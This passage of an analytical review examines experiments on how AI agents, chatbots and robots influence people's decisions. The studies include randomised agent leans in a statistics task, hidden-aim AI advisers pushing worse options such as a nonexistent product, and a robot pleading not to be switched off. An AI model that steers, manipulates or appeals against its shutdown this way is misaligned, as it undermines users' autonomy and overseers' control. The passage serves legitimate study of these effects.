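If 70% of analysts preferred the median for their own reasons and the agents had no influence, about 70% would pick it in both groups and the lean effect would be zero. About 70% of the analysts whose agents favoured the median would agree with their agent, but only 30% of the others would, so agreement would average 50%. We should therefore expect a follow rate of 50% from an agent that influences nobody. If 86% of people follow the lean whichever way it points, 86% choose A when the agent favours A and 14% choose it when the agent favours B, so the lean effect is 86 - 14 = 72 percentage points.

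The lean effect bears on actual autonomy because it estimates how people would have chosen if the agent had favoured the other option. If nobody picks an option to spite the agent, a lean effect of 72 percentage points means that 72% of choices would have changed had the coin landed the other way. If some people do react against the agent, the share is higher. Nobody can identify which choices depended on the coin, because each analyst sees the agent lean only one way on each decision.

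The lean effect compares two agents that favour opposite options, so it is usually larger than the effect of giving an agent to someone who would otherwise work alone. For example, if half the analysts would choose A unaided, and one agent raises that share to 86% while the other lowers it to 14%, each agent shifts the share by 36 points, but the lean effect is 72 points.

### The trial with analysts

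Anthropic's announcement of one such trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in October 2026 with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that distinguishes causes from correlations.

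The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. The data came from farms that had chosen whether to enrol, so the enrolled farms might have been more productive from the start.

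To reach an estimate, analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, from the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, gives the percentage of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured. Doubling each percentage and subtracting 100 gives an approximate lean effect.

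| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option | Approximate lean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% | 62 points |

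These decisions can easily change the answer. A farm that buys a lot more fertiliser may improve its yield per hectare but not its yield per unit of cost. Weighting by production lets a few large farms dominate the result. Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms improved with how much the others did over the same period, whereas levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity after allowing for known differences between them.

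A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the leans. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, adds that the agents had to argue for their assigned option without misrepresenting the data and give it up if the evidence went against it. Unlike the agent that hid the high earners from Ines, these agents were supposed to be honest, but an agent can argue honestly for one option without presenting the case for the other.

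Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates. The largest was the lean effect across the four analytical decisions, at 72 points (p < 0.001). On average, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time.

Another estimate concerned analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it favoured theirs. The registered estimate of the difference was 53 points (p < 0.001). The 6% is the baseline that Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists lacked, and it shows that almost all of the switching depended on the agent's disagreement. Still, the analysts kept their own choice in 40% of disagreements, so they didn't simply accept whatever the agent proposed.

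The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Rolling out the service was recommended by 54% of analysts when the agent favoured it and by 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. The registered estimate of the difference was 17 points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, points out in *Studio Anthropic* that this estimate is adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics and that the unadjusted result was significant (p = 0.037). It also reports that both tests were one-tailed, so they tested only for an effect in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, and neither result would then be significant.

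The remaining result is the most relevant to compliance. Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether the agent's lean led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as rolling out a service whose gain fell short of the board's threshold. An analyst who did that would be setting aside her own evidence. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.110). With only 50 analysts in the trial, the agents may have caused a good deal of this behaviour or none.

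The agent's preference plausibly had a smaller effect on the recommendation because, by that stage, analysts had their own figure and a threshold to compare it with. They had no such threshold when choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost.

But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the number. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each analyst's recommendation only from the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With at most 50 recommendations, the 82% has a margin of error of about 11 points or more, but it fits the large effects on the separate decisions. An analyst could reject the agent's opinion about what the board should do, apply the threshold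 scrupulously, and still reach a recommendation largely determined by the random assignment of the agent's leans.

### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. According to Mediafax, 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

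OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced analysts who felt that the recommendation was their own about as much as it influenced those who credited the agent with the leading role. If people could sense how much the agent had influenced them, the first group should have followed its leans less. Analysts who had followed the leans closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the rest. Felt ownership was therefore a poor guide to influence in this trial, although with 50 people split into two groups, only a large difference would have been detectable.

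The 52% figure is less damning than it looks because it concerns the recommendation, on which the agent had the least direct effect. An analyst who had compared her estimate with the threshold and drawn the obvious conclusion had some reason to call the recommendation hers, though she probably overlooked how much the estimate had depended on the agent. Almost half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own, so the group was not generally convinced of its independence.

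The gap between 77% and 15% is also hard to interpret, because an analyst could leave the agent out of her answer while knowing that it had persuaded her. When someone asks her why she weighted every farm equally, the natural reply is a reason for equal weights, not an account of who suggested them. People who have understood a good argument usually repeat it without saying where they learned it. To find out what she knew, the researchers would have to ask whether she would have chosen differently if the agent had argued for the other option.

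The omission still matters to readers of the report, whatever the analyst knew. The Greenfields board would have seen a professional's reasons for measuring yield per hectare, but no sign that the same professional would probably have argued for the other measure if the agent had been randomly assigned to favour it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The ownership ratings support this conclusion better than the missing mentions do, because the ownership question asked the analysts to compare the agent's part with their own.

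### Whether the analysts lost autonomy

TecnoAndroid rightly objects that both options on each decision were sound, and that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. The lean effect rules out prior agreement as the explanation for most of the analysts' choices, but it doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from considered deference, pressure or steering.

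Herdağdelen and colleagues write that the agent's randomly assigned preferences determined most of the analysis, whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along, and that the analysts' own accounts often did not reflect this influence. They are concerned about human judgement as a check on AI. If experts defer on such decisions, perhaps without knowing it, preferences built into AI systems will determine the answers to important questions in science and policy.

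That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the result is harmless, but it concerns the value of the analyst's oversight rather than her autonomy. If she considers two methods equally good, letting the agent choose between them leaves her autonomy intact but provides no check on its preference. The problem grows when many analysts use the same model. In the trial, coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly over the options. If every agent had favoured yield per hectare, and analysts had followed the agent's preference at the average rate, about 86% of the reports would have used that measure. A reader might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

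The effect on an analyst's autonomy depends largely on whether she would have cared about the difference between the options. The coin toss changed which option the agent argued for, but not the good reasons for each option. Suppose an analyst believes that a cooperative should serve its small farms as well as its large ones, which is a reason to count every farm equally. If her agent argues skilfully for weighting by production and small farms never come up, she may accept every argument she reads and still choose against her own values. An analyst with no view about small farms loses nothing by following the same advice, but the two analysts' records would look identical.

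The switching result is more worrying than the overall follow rate because these analysts already had a view and gave it up. It isn't conclusive, since they may have held the view weakly or heard a better argument. But both options were defensible and a coin flip decided which one the agent argued against, so the agent can't always have had the better argument.

IT之家 reports two remedies the researchers propose: agents could present the strongest arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The switching result gives some idea of how well asking first might work. The lean effect was 53 points for analysts who had already taken a side, compared with 72 points across all analytical decisions. Having a view seems to have protected them somewhat, but most of the effect remained. These analysts may also have been unusual in other ways, so even this modest protection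 is uncertain.

Presenting both sides seems more promising, and testing it would also be informative. Researchers could have an agent argue equally well for both options and then state a randomly assigned preference. If the lean effect nearly vanished, one-sided argument probably caused most of it. If the effect stayed large, people would be deferring to the preference itself. For everyday use, Turner similarly suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why the analyst might decide differently.

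The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their influence, and OBOZ.UA reports their warning that the effect may be weaker in ordinary work, depending on the analyst's own views, the clarity of the task and the model. The 72 points therefore measure how much an agent with a firm preference can influence analysts. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered a single task. Greenfields was also imaginary, and an analyst who had to defend her choices to real farmers might have considered the alternatives more carefully.

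IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the 50 analysts. But all of them were already practitioners, so the study compared more experienced experts with less experienced ones, and the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

The trial also doesn't show whether working with an agent improves an analysis. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without an agent. Six of those 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. The median time was 90 minutes without an agent and 65 with one. But the 11 weren't assigned to work alone, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, so their results can't show how much of the difference was due to the agent or which methods the other 50 would have chosen unaided.

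### Writing assistants with an assigned opinion

An agent can also favour an opinion without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. People in the treatment group had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. Everyone then completed a survey of their attitudes to social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

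The assistant's opinion affected both the posts and the survey answers. The effect on the posts would not be very surprising by itself. Someone who accepts a ready-made sentence to save time may end up with a post more favourable to social media than she is, and she might disown it if asked.

The survey is better evidence that people's opinions changed, because it asked for their views directly. Someone who had only gone along with the assistant's suggestions could have gone back to her own opinion in the survey. The change looks more like what Kelman called internalisation than compliance, although a survey right after the task can't show whether it lasted.

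The assistant could have changed people's minds in at least two ways. People may have found its arguments convincing, or they may have come to believe what they had just written, even if the assistant supplied the words. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show some people the suggestions without asking them to write anything. The distinction matters for autonomy because a person who weighs an argument and accepts it has a reason for her new opinion, while someone who adopts an opinion because it is already in her post may have none.

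This influence is also harder to guard against than open advice. The analysts knew that they were discussing methods with their agent. Someone who asks a writing assistant for help with wording has less reason to examine what it implies about the subject, and may never see the wording and the implication as separate. The shift in attitudes is also more notable than it would have been for an obscure topic, because most people have some experience of the question in the trial and probably already have an opinion on it.

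### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues secretly instructed some AI advisers to promote a worse option, whereas neither option was wrong in the trials with analysts and writers. They randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral adviser, one with the hidden aim, or one with both the hidden aim and a set of established manipulation tactics. People rated the options in each scenario before and after consulting their adviser.

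*PNAS* published the trial in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the details. The scenarios were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each had one option the researchers had designed to be best and three worse ones. The worse options included a nonexistent product, a purchase that locked the buyer into a subscription and, in the emotional scenarios, avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

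The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an increase in odds can sound larger than the change in the number of people affected. If 20% of people would otherwise prefer the worse option, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them by five gives 1.25, or about 56% of people. In the trial, the shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

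The manipulation tactics did no additional harm. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that a hidden aim is enough to change people's preferences. That seems plausible, since a language model with a goal can produce persuasive arguments without being given a list of techniques. But with so few people per adviser, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

The 72 points in the trial with analysts are the difference between two opposite leans, so they are not directly comparable with the 38 points here. If the analysts would have split evenly between the options when working alone, each lean moved them by about 36 points. The tasks and participants were too different for this similarity to mean much. Still, the agents in the trial with analysts had a very large influence, even though they were told to be honest and were advising experts. Forbidding an agent to deceive people may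 limit the harm it does without much reducing how far it determines their choices.

Most people seem to have been satisfied with the two manipulative advisers, whose aim was to get them to choose badly, though fewer called them helpful than the neutral adviser. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% called one manipulative adviser helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%.

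These ratings are only indirect evidence of awareness. A shopper may realise that a salesman is pushing the expensive model and still find the conversation helpful, because she learned what the models do. Asking people which option they thought the adviser favoured would have been a better test. Their answers would separate those who noticed the pressure from those who missed it, though a correct answer wouldn't show that someone had resisted.

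This trial gives stronger evidence than the one with analysts that influence made people's choices worse. Someone who comes to prefer a product that doesn't exist has a false belief, and acting on it can't serve her goals. The main weakness is that the goals came from the scenario, and the researchers defined the best option by the constraints they had written into it. A participant with no intention of buying a fitness tracker had little reason to stick to those constraints when faced with a persuasive adviser.

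## Experiments that add or remove social pressure

In the trials with randomised leans, analysts who were convinced by their agent and analysts who merely gave in left the same record. Researchers can distinguish the two by varying the pressure to agree. If fewer people agree with an agent when their answers are private, when the agent has gone or when refusing carries no penalty, part of the original agreement was compliance.

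| When people answer | If they complied | If they internalised the view |
|---|---|---|
| In public, with the agent present | They agree | They agree |
| In private, soon afterwards | They go back to their own view | They still agree |
| Some weeks later, with the agent gone | They hold their own view | Most still agree, though some have forgotten the argument |

Suppose 30% of analysts choose the average when they work alone. When they work with an agent that favours it, 80% choose it in a report the agent will comment on, but only 55% of a separate group choose it in a private note. The agent's influence is then 50 percentage points in public and 25 in private, so half of it depended on the audience. If the private figure drops to 40% after a month, the further fall is harder to interpret, because people also forget good arguments. Researchers therefore need an early private answer as well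 as a late one. They should also use separate groups for the public and private answers, because someone who has just defended the average in public may repeat it in private to be consistent.

Hiding a participant's answer from a chatbot does not make it private if the researchers still read it. A participant who was complying to please the researchers will keep doing so.

### Robots that tell people to carry on

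*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would obey a robot that told them to continue a tedious task. For half of the participants, the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, and for the rest it was Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a child-like voice. Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. They were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter gave up to four increasingly firm prods, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue". If the person still refused, the experimenter stopped the session.

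*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of people continued to the end with the man and 46% with the robot. These percentages fit groups as small as 14 and 13 people (12 of 14 and 6 of 13). If the groups were that small, the true rate for the robot could be anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters.

People argued with the robot, proposed compromises and pointed out that they were free to leave, and many then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken. This is unusually direct evidence of compliance, because people said what they wanted and then did something else. But the early prods gave a reason, that the researchers needed more data, whereas the later ones only insisted. People who resumed work after hearing the reason may have accepted it, while those who gave way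 only at the fourth prod probably had not, so it would help to know how many gave way at each prod.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work with a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggested that its apparent authority mattered more.

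In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire emergency. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of to the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly.

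Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* studied 42 volunteers, some of whom saw the robot make obvious errors during the emergency. People questioned the robot's directions only after seeing these errors, and even then a few followed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This experiment provides less evidence about social pressure than the one with the files. A robot that points to an exit doesn't insist on anything, and people may have deferred to it because they assumed it had information about the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. People may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment, which would mean they were complying with the researchers.

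### Obeying the machine or the experimenter

The same doubt applies to the file-renaming experiments. The robot stood in for the experimenter and demanded more data on behalf of the university that had recruited the participants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers noted that people may transfer the authority from the robot to a person. The later finding about autonomy fits this, because if people had obeyed the robot as an authority in its own right, it should probably have mattered whether they thought someone was operating it by remote control.

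Researchers can separate the machine's influence from the experimenter's by having them ask for opposite things. In Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, the experimenter told 106 students to switch off a Nao robot after a short task with it. As each student reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Seventy-one students switched it off and 35 did not.

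Those 35 were not following the experimenter's instruction, but they may not all have been complying with the robot either. The researchers also stopped timing when a student said that she didn't know what to do, so some of the 35 may simply have been unsure. Others may have guessed, correctly, that the plea was part of the study. The experimenter was controlling the robot from behind a partition. And a student who felt sorry for the robot had her own reason to leave it on, even though she was wrong to think it feared the dark.

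Whether the students had worked with the robot as equals, supervised it or only talked to it made no significant difference to their decision. Őrsi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the experimenter merely mentioned that people could switch the robot off if they liked. About a third left it on after it protested, a similar share to that in the later experiment. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the experimenter's instruction had no effect, but it clearly didn't get everyone to switch the robot off.

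A fuller design would vary the robot's and the experimenter's requests independently. Suppose people stay at a dull task 70% of the time when both the robot and the experimenter ask them to, 50% when only the experimenter does, 40% when only the robot does and 20% when neither does. The robot's request then adds 20 percentage points whether or not the experimenter asks, and the experimenter's request adds 30 whether or not the robot asks.

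Participants may still suspect that the researchers hope they will obey the robot. To estimate how much this suspicion affects obedience, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they expect people to ignore the robot. If the two halves obey about equally often, a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain much of the obedience.

### Groups of robots and AI agents

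Pressure can also come from being the only one to disagree. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. The right answer was obvious, yet people went along with the group on about a third of these trials. They conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many had not changed their minds about the lines.

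Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with three Nao robots. They assigned 60 adults to answer alone, after three people or after the three robots, with 20 in each group. On 12 of the 18 trials, the people or robots all gave the same wrong answer. On these trials, adults who answered after the people made significantly more mistakes than those who answered alone, but adults who answered after the robots did not. Twenty people per group are too few to rule out a small effect of the robots, but the results rule out one as large as the effect of the human group.

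Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. The 22 children who answered after the robots were less accurate than the 21 who answered alone, but only on trials where the robots were wrong. On those trials, 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen randomly between the two wrong lines.

The children believed they were taking an eye test at their school, and the experimenter had presented the robots as fellow participants, with names and eye contact. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been responding to the authority an adult had given the robots. They reply that this would still be peer pressure from robots, since most robots will have owners who may exert influence through them. That is a reasonable point about the risk to children, but it doesn't show whose approval the children wanted. The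 experiment also had no private condition, so we don't know whether any children came to believe the robots. Letting some of them write their answers where neither the robots nor the experimenter could see would have helped answer both questions.

A group of AI agents can exert pressure without giving wrong answers or making demands. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 127 people for a game about describing an abstract shape. Each group had 24 members, some of them AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the game paired members at random, and both partners wrote a sentence describing the same shape before seeing each other's. Human players earned more when the two sentences were similar. They knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were in the group.

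In the main comparison, AI agents made up between none and three quarters of the group. A few agents made the final descriptions slightly more similar, larger minorities and an even split made them less similar, and a large majority restored the similarity. People and agents settled on descriptions like a sitting rabbit when three of the 24 members were agents, but on triangles and squares when 18 were.

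After the game, people rated how much they agreed with the group's final description. Those in the group with 18 agents agreed with it less than those in the group with three (p = 0.004), although both groups had converged about equally well. People's public behaviour differed from their private opinions, as would be expected if they were complying. They had an obvious motive to comply, since they earned money by matching their partners whether or not they liked the description.

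Only six people played in the group with 18 agents, and they all influenced one another, so this is closer to one observation than to six. People also often have sensible reasons to follow a convention. Someone who prefers "rabbit" can sensibly write "triangle" if everyone else does, just as a driver can keep to the left without thinking it the better side. Asking the players to describe the shape again, alone and for no money, would be useful because those who had only been matching their partners should go back to "rabbit".

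### How it feels to follow orders

Compliance may also change how people experience what they do. In the first experiment of Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), *Only giving orders?*, women took part in groups of three and swapped roles. One sat at a keyboard and could earn five cents each time she gave another a painful electric shock. In one condition she decided for herself whether to give the shock, and in the other the third woman stood beside her and ordered her to give it or not.

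The 35 women whose data the researchers analysed rated their responsibility at 89% on average when they had decided for themselves, compared with 41% under orders. They also judged the gap between pressing the key and hearing a tone to be longer under orders (487 ms against 437 ms), which the researchers take as a sign of weaker agency. The ratings are the better evidence, given the problems with intentional binding, but *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out that someone who has hurt another person may play down her own part to avoid blame.

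Orders did not lead to many more shocks. Women gave about 29 of a possible 60 shocks when free to choose and ordered about 32 when in command. So much worse behaviour under orders can't explain the drop in felt responsibility.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, the experimenter gave the orders. In this one, they came from another participant who would soon be taking orders herself, so people can feel less responsible even when the person giving the orders isn't their superior. The orders still got their authority from the experiment's rules, however. In a second version, the researchers explicitly told the women at the keyboard to follow every order, and their sense of responsibility again fell, from 83% to 37%.

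In *When robots tell you what to do*, Barlas (2019) compared key presses that people chose freely with ones that a human or a humanoid robot told them to make. People felt more control over the free ones, and whether the human or the robot gave the instruction made little difference. This may be because any instruction leaves people nothing to choose. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment without orders in which people felt more agency the more options they had, and least when they had only one. To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers would have to compare presses of the left key made under orders with presses made when only the left key works.

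### Predictions that change choices without a request

Some influence remains even when nobody asks for anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,305 people faced a choice based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers falsely told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take box B alone.

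The contents of the boxes are fixed, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only box B. Yet 41 of 100 people left box A behind when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled box B. In a larger study of 601 people, 42% to 45% left box A behind with an AI and 15% did so with a random process. Across both studies, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of leaving box A behind by 3.39.

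Naito and Shirado argue that these people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. On this view, a person who takes only box B has good news about what it contains. This needn't be irrational, and some decision theorists defend it. But it makes sense only if the predictor is accurate enough. If *p* is the chance that the prediction is right, the expected payoffs are:

box B only = 3*p*

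both boxes = *p* × 1 + (1 - *p*) × 4 = 4 - 3*p*

Taking only box B is better when *p* is above two thirds. Participants in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which gives an expected payoff of $1.86 for box B alone and $2.14 for both. Those who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both. Some participants will have thought it more accurate than the average estimate, but the theory that people were weighing the evidence doesn't explain the result well.

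In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the outcome of each. For one group, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. In the last round, 30.6% of this group still took only box B, after four rounds in which it had been empty.

Asking people to answer in private would not have exposed this influence, because the AI hadn't recommended an option that they could pretend to prefer. They were pursuing their own goal, presumably to earn money, based on a false belief about the AI. The researchers gave them that belief, so the effect also depended on people trusting the researchers. Human predictions can have this effect too. In a study with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

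### What people do once the demand is gone

Motivation researchers have long used a free-choice period to see whether people keep doing an activity when no one demands or rewards it. In the early 1970s, Edward Deci had students solve puzzles, paid some of them, and then left the room for a few minutes on a pretext. The students could keep solving puzzles, read magazines or do nothing while someone secretly timed them. Those who had been paid tended to lose interest once the money stopped.

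A free-choice period would be a poor test of the people who renamed files for a robot, because it mainly measures enjoyment. Even someone who sincerely accepted that the researchers needed the renamed files wouldn't be expected to rename more for fun. To test for acceptance, researchers should offer options that are about equally pleasant and easy. For example, after Ines had submitted her report, they could tell her that the study was over and offer to send her a summary of next year's wages, with either the average or the median. If she had only complied with the agent, she should now ask for the median.

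Even an unwatched choice can reflect pressure that people put on themselves. In a 1991 paper, Richard Ryan, Richard Koestner and Deci found that people whose self-esteem was at stake sometimes kept working at a task in their free time without reporting much interest in it. They recommended checking whether time spent on the task correlated with reported interest.

Delayed follow-ups remove more of the original pressure, but they are rare in this field. Glawe and colleagues call for studies of robots that go beyond short laboratory tasks. Some persuasion studies have included delayed follow-ups. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. In a large British study of political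 persuasion published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI remained after a month.

The difference doesn't show that the British participants had been complying. They gave their opinions in a survey, where they had little to gain by pretending, and they will have heard other political arguments in the following month. Someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may hear far fewer arguments for it. Both results are evidence that participants weren't mainly being polite to the AI, although people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent.

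Persistence does not rule out manipulation either. If an adviser with a hidden aim persuaded someone to want a nonexistent product, that person would probably still want it a month later.

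## Experiments that test whether people act on reasons they accept

The effects of steering and habitual deference can outlast any pressure, so researchers also have to examine how a choice relates to the person's reasons. They can change the reasons while keeping the advice the same, or reveal the influence and let people choose again. They can also test how well people recognise their own choices, or ask what people would pay to decide for themselves.

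### The same advice with better or worse reasons

Suppose an agent recommends the average to several groups of analysts, 30% of whom would choose it unaided. It tells one group that the city will fund the course from extra tax revenue and so needs to know the total gain in wages, which is a good reason. It tells another group, just as fluently, that the average is the older of the two measures, which is irrelevant. The last group gets only the recommendation. These are invented shares choosing the average:

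| What the agent adds | Analysts who weigh reasons | Analysts who merely defer | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good reason | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| An irrelevant reason | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| No reason | 30% | 60% | 45% |

In the mixed group, the recommendation alone adds 15 percentage points to the unaided share, and the good reason adds another 20. Mere deference and pressure can't explain those 20 points, because every group received the same recommendation. Steering could still explain them if the agent left out the good reasons on the other side. Finding that good reasons added nothing wouldn't show a loss of autonomy either, because the analysts might have thought through their decision to defer.

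Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, compared advice with and without an argument. In May 2023, they gave each person advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, then asked whether pushing him would be right. They attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The analysis covers 1,269 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

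| Adviser | Argument included | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect, but adding an argument made no significant difference. The argument may still have made the advice easier to defend. People who followed ChatGPT rated the plausibility of its advice at 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and justify their answer afterwards. Alternatively, the arguments may have told them nothing new, since anyone who has read the story knows that five lives are more than one and that pushing the man would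 kill him.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) also tested bad reasons. Its 663 participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour an agreement to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. They answered on a scale from -50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), received an AI system's advice to take the selfish option, and answered again. The advice came with good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that fortune-telling squirrels foresaw great things for anyone who sold at the higher price.

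Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more effective than advice without reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice unless something about it looks obviously wrong.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for no reasons. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so good reasons could have had up to twice the effect of none. The neutral version also mentioned both prices, so readers could easily have supplied the reason "you would get $100 more" themselves.

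An earlier experiment in the same paper makes it harder to argue that people deferred after careful thought, because their deference did not depend on the AI system's record. Some people had received sensible advice from the system, and others had received inappropriate and rambling advice. Those who had received sensible advice trusted the system much more, but its advice on the test dilemma did not influence them more than it influenced the others.

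People seem to notice absurd reasons more readily than merely poor ones. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI advice about health claims, advice with a bad explanation changed beliefs as much as advice with none, and more plausible explanations worked only slightly better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that people used the explanations to tell right advice from wrong. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, and adding a rationale did not significantly change how closely they followed the recommendation.

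### Advisers who share a person's values or only her conclusion

A reason can be good in general but not matter to a particular person, so in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tailored the reasons to each participant. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

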